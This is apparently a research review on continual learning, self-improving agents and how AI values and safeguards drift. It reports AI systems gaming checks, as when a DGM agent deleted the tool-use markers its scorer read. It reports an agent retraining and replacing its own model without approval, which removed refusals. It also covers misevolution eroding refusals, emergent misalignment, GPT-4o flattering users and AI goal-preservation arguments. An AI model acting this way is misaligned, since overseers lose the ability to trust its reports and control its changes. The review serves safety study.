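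*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), restricts where the new knowledge goes. They gave a model a memory layer with a million slots, of which it looks up only a few for each token. Updating every slot that the new material touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also do general work such as handling grammar. So they score each slot:

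score = share of lookups in the new material × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, in this case 1,000 batches of web text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, because log(1001/1001) is zero. A slot that only nine batches use has its share multiplied by about 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

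The model learned 1,000 trivia facts this way, one at a time, and its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%. Training the whole network reduced that score by 89%, and training LoRA adapters by 71%, so keeping an update small is not enough to prevent forgetting. The original method required a model with a memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and again finds little forgetting. Full fine-tuning taught the model less and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

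In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a network whose parts learn at different speeds. They say that in today's language models, attention adapts to every new token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Their design, Hope, adds blocks that update at various rates in between. Fast blocks pick up new information and soon lose it, while slow blocks retain knowledge for longer, and knowledge lost from one block can partly be restored from another. They tested Hope on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents, and call the results promising, though the design reduces forgetting without ruling it out.

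Test-time training also changes the weights, but for temporary use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a model trains on a document as it reads, predicting each next token and updating some of its weights after every thousand or so tokens. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed partner layer that preserves older knowledge. Before release, the developer trains the starting weights to suit this later learning, and the model can return to them for the next document.

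On documents of 128,000 tokens, a model with three billion weights predicted text slightly better than a standard model that looks back over everything, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it kept the gist of a text better than the details. It found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, against 99% for the standard model. Because the network changes as it reads, this is the closest result so far to the kind of learning that Byrnes thinks context alone cannot provide. But Tandon and colleagues measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could form new concepts.

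Few commercial products use any of this. Cursor's frequent retraining of Composer is still the main example. One obstacle is that most of the research methods need better teaching material than ordinary use supplies. SEAL's training requires passages with questions and answers, and self-distillation requires a good demonstration for each request, which few conversations contain. Some related methods need less. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes one, SDPO, whose teacher receives feedback such as error messages, which a coding assistant gets plenty of.

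### What retention methods protect

These methods do not distinguish safeguards from other behaviours. A model's refusal to help with a weapon, for example, depends on its weights, like everything else it has learned. A retention method will preserve that refusal only if the developer includes it, deliberately or by chance, in what the method protects.

How well replay preserves a behavior depends on which old examples the developer keeps. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 examples drawn uniformly at random from 100,000, and 50 of those 100,000 show the model refusing a dangerous request. Each of the 50 has a 1% chance of selection, so there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of them. Sparse memory finetuning has a similar weakness because it protects the slots that ordinary web text uses often, and could therefore overwrite a slot that matters mainly for refusals. A developer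 who anticipates the problem can fix it with little effort by adding refusals to the replay sample or to the web text used to choose which slots to protect.

Continual backpropagation could be riskier, because it scores units by their recent activity. If a unit stays silent for 500 updates, its score falls below 1% of its earlier value, even if the unit is essential in a rare emergency. Dohare and colleagues designed the score to find units that contribute little, but a safeguard that works well may also score low because it seldom has to act.

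Tests can also miss the loss. The average score in the self-distillation experiment fell by only one point, while instruction-following fell by much more. A set of tests that doesn't cover refusals would not show any change in them. *Continual Learning* recommends testing refusals separately, citing a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to give harmful answers.

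Preventing forgetting can also preserve unwanted behaviour. If a model is released with a bad habit, EWC will make the habit harder to train out later, provided the old data marked the weights behind it as important. A model that has lost plasticity will also be hard to correct, because correcting it means teaching it something new. Developers can only choose to protect behaviours that exist at the time. A system that keeps learning will acquire others after release, and somebody will have to decide which to protect and which to remove.

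## AI systems that change themselves or build their successors

People wrote the rules for all of these learning methods, including the options that SEAL chooses from. But a system can also change the software around its model, the procedure that improves it or the weights themselves, and it can help build the model that replaces it. Any of these changes could make the system worse, so each has to be judged before later changes build on it. Under the earliest detailed proposal, a system could make a change only if it was certain to be an improvement.

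### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. While the machine works on its problem, it also searches for proofs about itself. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the machine's initial software, and a utility function, usually the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life.

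Schmidhuber's *The New AI* explains how a rewrite happens. A reserved part of memory holds a candidate program called switchprog, which could replace any of the machine's software but normally doesn't run. The proof searcher tries one method of proof after another, and the machine runs switchprog only when it has proved that

expected utility if switchprog runs now > expected utility if the search continues

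The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A successful proof therefore shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

Some changes can meet this condition. If a new sorting routine always returns the same list as the old one in fewer steps, a proof may be fairly short. But suppose a coding assistant is considering adding a tool that runs tests. The benefit depends on how a language model with billions of weights will respond to the tool and on what programmers will ask for next month, and no one has axioms from which to derive either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives a similar example, in which a testing tool designed for one set-up may confuse an agent that works with another, and concludes that such proofs are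 impossible in practice.

The machine is also limited in principle. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. If the claim that a rewrite is useful is such a statement, the machine will not make the rewrite, however good it is. A proof also guarantees improvement only as measured by the utility function in the axioms, so if people wrote the wrong function, the machine would prove that its changes serve the wrong goal.

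### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, drops the proof and tests each change. It starts with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
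2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive lets the DGM return to a version that looked unpromising at first. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

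Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages. The agents gave themselves finer control over viewing and editing files. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The researchers then tried the best agents with other models and on the benchmark they had not evolved on:

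| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains with other models show that the agents had found better ways of working, not just adapted to one model. Some of the measured improvement was still luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, a drop one would expect after choosing the highest of many noisy scores.

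Zhang and colleagues also tested the more important question of whether the agents became better at improving agents. They compared the DGM with a version in which the first agent, itself unchanged, made all the changes. That version gained at first but soon levelled off, which is good evidence that self-modification helped. However, the DGM could not alter its archive or its rule for picking parents, and its underlying model stayed the same throughout. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns and colleagues (2025) had similar success with an agent that edits its own code without this kind of open-ended search. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench tasks.

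A change can raise an agent's test score without improving the agent, which is a weakness of testing that proof was meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues found a case of this when they used the DGM to reduce agents' false reports of using tools. Their scoring program looked for markers that the system recorded when an agent used a tool. One agent removed the markers, which disabled the check without fixing the fault. The researchers could trace this because the archive records every change. They also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and found no sign of harmful behaviour elsewhere.

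Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the DGM, has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. It reports that two years of such work have produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints. Developers now try to forbid such shortcuts. The instructions in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tell the agent to make one focused change and to leave the tests and the evaluation software alone. But an agent can ignore its instructions, so it would be safer to keep the scoring program where the agent can't write to it, as long as the agent also can't tamper with the records the program reads.

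### Changing the improver and the weights

An agent in the DGM changes itself by editing its own code, so getting better at coding should also make it better at changing itself. The DGM relies on this overlap, which doesn't carry over to other work. An agent that learns to write better poetry, for example, has not learned to edit software.

*Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the DGM, deals with this by putting two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can therefore rewrite the procedure that produces later versions. In the notation of the opening section, both the improver, I, and the thing being improved, X, can now change. This fits the definition of recursive self-improvement more closely than the DGM does, provided the new improver is better than the old one.

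How well a system can improve itself depends heavily on the model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports an attempt to run Hyperagents with three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three produced only empty or broken changes. The researchers also found a leak in how the system set up its Polyglot-style tests. It hid the answers from the agent but left the project's version history, where the agent could look for them. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and agreed to the fix, which was to delete the history. The older models in the original experiments may never have used the leak, but a system that searches for higher scores is likely to find such a flaw eventually.

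Other successors change how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This makes sense because an agent with a good score may still be a poor starting point for further changes. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is designed to diagnose faults better without running more benchmark tasks. Both still change the agent's software and compare versions.

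By November 2026 some systems could edit their own weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model edits its own weights without any further training and gets better at mathematics over consecutive rewrites. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act in simulated environments. The agent examines its own behaviour, finds a direction in its internal activity that relates to a fault, and adjusts one layer with what mathematicians call a rank-one update:

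new W = old W + u × vᵀ

W is the layer's table of weights, and u and v are two lists of numbers. For an input x, the edit shifts the layer's output in the direction u by an amount that depends on how closely x matches v. If the table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the 10,000 numbers in u and v fully describe an edit that can change all 25 million weights. In the experiment, one such edit changed how the agent began its replies and reduced wasted steps. The agent then completed more tasks at a lower cost in thousands of new trials. Of four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion weights found an edit that lasted.

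A developer can remove this kind of change by subtracting u × vᵀ, which is much more precise than restoring a saved copy. But this works cleanly only if nothing else depends on the edit. After a hundred further edits, each tested with the earlier ones in place, subtracting the first could disturb the rest.

A system can also intervene while a network is being trained. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that reads a network's internal state during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. The agent also builds its own tools for doing so. Previously, people set most of these before training began.

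### An agent that retrained its own model

Researchers designed all of these systems to modify themselves, but an agent can also modify itself as part of an ordinary job. The security company Irregular found this in an experiment, published in September 2026 as *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The experiment used a model whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. One copy of the model acted as a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same file.

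The application translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular made up. For example, if a user asked for a new column equal to the rating minus 1.09, the application had to write the kelp command for it. The application scored 0% on the test queries before the agent started work.

Irregular told the agent that users were receiving wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was causing the errors, fine-tuned that model and replaced the old version. From then on, new sessions of the coding agent also ran on the weights the earlier session trained.

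Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. The model's ability also mattered, since capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the update.

The retraining affected more than kelp queries. Irregular showed that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. The model could also absorb sensitive information during training and repeat it after losing access to the source. Since every service used the same weights, a repair to one application could remove a safeguard from all of them, including the coding agent. A test of kelp queries would show that the application had improved but would not reveal the lost safeguard.

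This experiment shows that an agent can modify itself without being asked, but not how often this happens in real companies. The set-up made retraining a sensible choice, because the model knew nothing about kelp and the agent had everything it needed to retrain the model. The result does not suggest that the agent was trying to gain power or escape its safeguards, since fine-tuning is a normal way to teach a model a new language. This makes the risk easy to overlook, because a rule against deliberate self-improvement would not cover an agent that was fixing a bug.

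Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may change the model, and separately evaluating and approving any resulting model. In this case, a company could have prevented the replacement by letting the agent read the weights but not overwrite them. The agent could still have trained a new version and submitted it for review.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems help build their successors inside AI companies, with their developers' full approval. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation of the process, with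 no need for human intervention.

The work left to people depends on what researchers call taste: choosing good problems, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and training small language models. To keep programming skill from affecting the results, the model under test only described experiments in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

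Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. They then compared how much computing each side needed:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end was above the experts' level of 1.

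The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, but the 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of about 5-fold to 130-fold. The quality of the final results did not accelerate in the same way. Relative to the experts' scores, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023.

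These findings are compatible because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose scores are about 5% higher throughout would match the expert's final score in about 20 hours, giving it a multiplier of about 2. A small advantage in quality can therefore save a lot of computing. This is useful to a company that is short of chips, but it doesn't mean the research is twice as good.

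TasteVal also gives the model its problem in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback. Choosing the problem may be harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a body of earlier papers, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with what human researchers later published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were fairly good at finding the general directions people pursued, but had more trouble turning these into the particular approaches people chose. This measure rewards agreement with human researchers, so it would penalise an agent for a good idea that nobody else had. TasteVal avoids this by scoring what the experiments achieved.

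Neither benchmark tests a complete loop in which a system improves its own ability to do research and then repeats the process. A September survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), which has the same title as Chen and colleagues' *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the evidence for such loops. It found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies it reviewed did not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Showing that would require many rounds, independent tests of the results and controls for the resources used. Otherwise, a system might seem to be speeding up when it was only using more computing power.

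### When improvement speeds up

Experts disagree about how far automation can go, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), which reports on a workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, traces the disagreement to their underlying assumptions. One of the most important is how quickly research gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. A simple model makes this precise. Let A be the level of AI software, such as how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing, and let R be all the research effort so far. Then suppose that

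A = R^r

where r measures the returns to research. To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take:

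| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 |
| 1 | the same length | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 |

Even when AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion. The model also can't hold forever, because with r at 2, the doublings would shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Software would instead approach some limit and r would fall, so the acceleration would end in a slowdown.

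Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For example, if software doubled in efficiency every 12 months while cumulative effort doubled every 18, r would be 18/12, or 1.5. The estimate depends on what counts as effort, since r would be 0.67 if effort doubled every 8 months instead. Estimates that Epoch AI published in 2024 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs, ranged from below 1 to above 1, with wide margins of error. They also come from periods when people did the research, and AI systems doing the research might find the later problems easier or harder than people did.

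Another difficulty is that research needs chips as well as researchers. Companies added both in the past, and if computing for experiments grew faster than research staff, anyone who estimates r from staff numbers alone will credit the staff with progress that came from the chips. The estimate will then be too high for a period when the number of chips is fixed.

The model can include this limit. Suppose the speed of research depends on AI labour raised to the power a and on experimental computing raised to the power 1 − a. With computing fixed, doubling A multiplies the speed of research by 2^a instead of 2, so each doubling takes

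2^(1/r − a)

times as long as the last. Progress now accelerates only if r × a is above 1. With r at 2 and a at 0.5, the factor is exactly 1, and the acceleration disappears. The limit is tighter still if labour can't substitute for experiments at all. If half the time in a project goes on waiting for experiments, and nothing shortens them, then even instant thinking and programming would only double the pace. The same arithmetic applies to the decisions that people keep. If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest in no time, research speeds up at most tenfold.

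However, the limit on computing isn't entirely fixed. More efficient software can run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, although tests at the scale of the newest models may still require a lot of computing. Researchers with better taste also need fewer experiments to reach a result, which is what TasteVal measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an AI Futures Project model that forecasts AI progress, the estimated chance that improving taste would be enough to produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution because it assumes that the three-month doubling will continue and that eight tasks on one chip represent research at a leading company.

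Even a modest acceleration would make growth harder to control. AISI warns that capabilities could advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. Suppose a thorough safety assessment takes three months. In the example with r at 2, that is a quarter of the time the first doubling takes, but as long as the entire fifth doubling. If an assessment began at the start of the fifth doubling and the developer didn't wait for the results, they would describe a system half as capable as the one it was already building on.

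## How a system's values and safeguards change as it learns

A safety assessment can go out of date even when a system's abilities hardly change, because learning also alters what the system tends to do. Developers train models to refuse some requests, tell the truth and ask before taking drastic steps. People usually mean tendencies like these when they talk about a language model's values.

Suppose a coding assistant does 1,000 ordinary jobs and keeps whatever helped it finish them. Caution helped with none of the jobs and slowed a few down, so the assistant now has plenty of evidence for going ahead and none for stopping. This happened without anyone teaching it to be reckless, because the feedback measured only finished work.

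A system's values could change in this way, through experience that nobody selected for safety. They could also change if the system reflects on its values and reduces them to fewer, broader ones, or if values spread from one copy to another through shared memory. The evidence for these three routes varies widely.

### Learning from ordinary work

Before release, developers choose what a model trains on. They can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. If a system keeps learning after release, it learns from whatever its users ask for and reward, and it may pick up material the developers filtered out. Jobs change people in a similar way; someone paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time.

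This kind of change is well documented in experiments, even when the weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had agents do harmless web and household tasks and store short lessons from them. The agents retrieved the three most relevant lessons at each step of later work. When given harmful requests, agents built on each of the seven models tested carried out more of them than before.

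Longer prompts can make models behave worse whatever they contain, so the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
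| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the change. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, although each lesson was harmless by itself. Safety fell early and did not recover in runs of several hundred steps.

Zhao and colleagues also examined cases in which a lesson turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the lesson supplied a routine for completing tasks, or an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lesson mainly helped the agent put its output in the right format. Those agents became better at completing harmful tasks, but not necessarily more willing to attempt them. A test that only counts completed harmful tasks can't distinguish greater ability from greater willingness.

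Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

### Agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies a wider range of changes. It uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent develops itself in a harmful way that nobody intended.

The first tests covered models that had trained themselves, including several from Absolute Zero, which sets its own coding tasks. All became less safe, even when the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Tests every ten steps of a 200-step run showed a gradual decline. An agent that operates a computer also no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites, which looks like ordinary forgetting.

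They then tested two systems with fixed weights on requests for harmful code. One was a coding agent that had spent three rounds fixing software faults and writing down strategies that worked. The other was a workflow (the series of steps an agent follows) that an optimiser had revised 20 times to solve more programming problems.

| System and measure | Before | After | After adding a safety instruction |
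|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The optimised workflow, which seemed harmless, generated three answers independently and combined them into one. It tended to favour the most detailed answer, which may be the one that works when somebody asks for malicious software. Two added instructions improved safety, but neither restored it to its original level. One was for the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, and the other was for the workflow to consider safety when combining answers.

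Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Tests through round 50 showed no sign of trouble, but at round 60 the agent's safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent, whose memories showed that reassurance pleased patients, recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The results show how easily misleading memories can misdirect a model, but not how often agents would form such memories on their own, because the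 researchers designed these to mislead.

The findings on tools are weaker evidence of changing values. In 25 pairs of tasks, the agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where a security flaw would matter. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But a model can write insecure code before it has learned from any tasks, so the unsafe behavior may reflect a lack of skill that becomes more harmful when the tool is reused.

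The saved skills that many agents now use can preserve harmful behaviour after its original cause has gone. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard practice. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same script again.

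The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, nine tasks were malicious, nine were related but harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the saved skills. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent software and learning method, and in 15 of those combinations the harm carried over to the new session. Learning usually also made the agents more useful, so a developer who compared the methods by usefulness alone would have missed the problem.

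For one agent, checking skills both when it saved them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. However, all the agents ran on the same language model, and malicious users accounted for nine in 21 tasks, a share that would be rare in practice.

### When a narrow lesson changes general behaviour

Updating a model's weights can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't occur when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. It seems to have mattered that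 the assistant was giving bad code to someone who had asked for good code, since the flaws alone did not cause the change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding a model for wrong answers also produced the effect, even though a reward carries far less information than a set of examples.

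To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, or features. They compared the features before and after training and found one they linked to a toxic character. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model already contained the character, and training on bad advice made it more active.

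*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this with four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. If this is right, the models already had features that can produce misaligned answers when they were released, and tests before release may not have activated them.

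It is less clear how often ordinary use would produce the effect. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not malicious in general. When good and bad examples were mixed, the result depended on the proportion of bad ones. The effect was easy to reverse, since 200 good examples suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, but a developer has to notice the problem before fixing it.

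### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions in an update to GPT-4o, which it released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update unintentionally made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

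The update made several changes, including adding a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest answer gets 0.84 and the flattering one 0.74. If they count for half, the honest answer gets 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. Training then favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed and each may be useful by itself.

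The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

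OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may like a flattering answer at first but be worse off for it later, and an immediate rating can't capture that harm.

People chose the rewards for GPT-4o, trained the update and approved its release, so the model was not learning continually. The mistake still got past several human checks that a system that updates itself might not have, which makes the case more worrying for such systems. However, OpenAI could reverse the change for everybody within days because it served one shared model and had kept the old version. Reversing it would have been harder if every user's copy had learned separately.

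### Reflection on values

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. It could look for the reason behind several rules and start to treat them as examples of one broader principle. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation. Suppose a coding assistant has learned to write tests, keep its code simple and ask before deleting files. It might conclude that these rules all exist to prevent software faults, and save that conclusion in its notes. Later, it finds some files that no program uses. Deleting them can't cause a fault, so under its new principle it doesn't have to ask. But the team may have wanted it to ask because the files were valuable to them for some other reason.

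This process can also improve values. A person who considers why cruelty to people is wrong may come to care about animals. But someone who reduces all of ethics to preventing suffering might conclude that killing everybody would be right.

An agent can think about how to achieve a goal without questioning the goal, and developers may train agents not to question their instructions. But planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and an agent may extend this habit to its larger aims. Conflicting instructions, an unfamiliar situation or a new understanding of the world could prompt it to do so. Such reflection matters more once an agent has lasting memory, because it can then keep its conclusions.

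This route is still a prediction, and researchers disagree about how likely it is. The misevolution experiments don't demonstrate it. The customer-service agent adopted a crude rule because of a rating, without reconsidering why it should serve customers well. If agents do start to revise their values, notes in plain language would give developers a chance to catch it early.

### Spread between copies

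Copies of a model that share a memory could pass on values as well as skills. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a harmful principle. A test of 1,000 sessions before release has only a 1% chance of finding the problem, but the chance that at least one session will save such a principle within 30 days is 95%. A saved principle affects only one user if every user has a separate memory, but it could affect all sessions if they share one.

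Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that some values would spread more easily than others. An agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to influence other copies, because they could help it achieve that goal, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task has little reason to do so. The ambitious goal could arise rarely, and only in real use, so the model wouldn't need to deceive its developers during testing.

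Something like this has happened in a much cruder form. For a time Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and Redwood Research counts this as a character trait that spread through text on the internet. The saved skills that Mao and colleagues studied also carried unsafe procedures from one session to the next, but not goals. There is no known case of a deployed model deliberately spreading a long-term goal to other copies through shared memory.

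When it wrote, Redwood Research thought deliberate spread was still quite unlikely because models were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its risk report on Claude Mythos. Redwood largely agreed with that reason but expected models to overcome these limits soon.

### Whether a rational agent would keep its goals

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the well-known argument that almost all sufficiently capable AI systems would protect their goals from change. A system whose goal is to win at chess would judge a proposed change by whether it leads to more wins. A change that made the system lose interest in chess would lead to fewer wins, so the system would judge it to be bad.

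In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro allows some exceptions. A system might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, or delete part of a goal to save memory. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when the argument holds. Their agent chooses an action and also chooses what kind of agent it will be at the next step. It keeps its goals if it values each choice as

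value = E[u(next outcome) + γ × value of what the changed agent will then do]

where γ discounts later outcomes and u is its present utility function, a score for how good outcomes are, which it also uses to judge everything that follows.

Consider a chess program that scores 1 for a win and wins half its games. Through a bug, it can rewrite its utility function so that every outcome scores 1. It would then play carelessly and win a tenth of its games. With γ at 0.9, counting from the next game, different kinds of agent would value the choices as follows:

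| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| By its present goal, assuming its play won't change | 5 | 5 |
| By its present goal, foreseeing how it will play | 5 | 1 |

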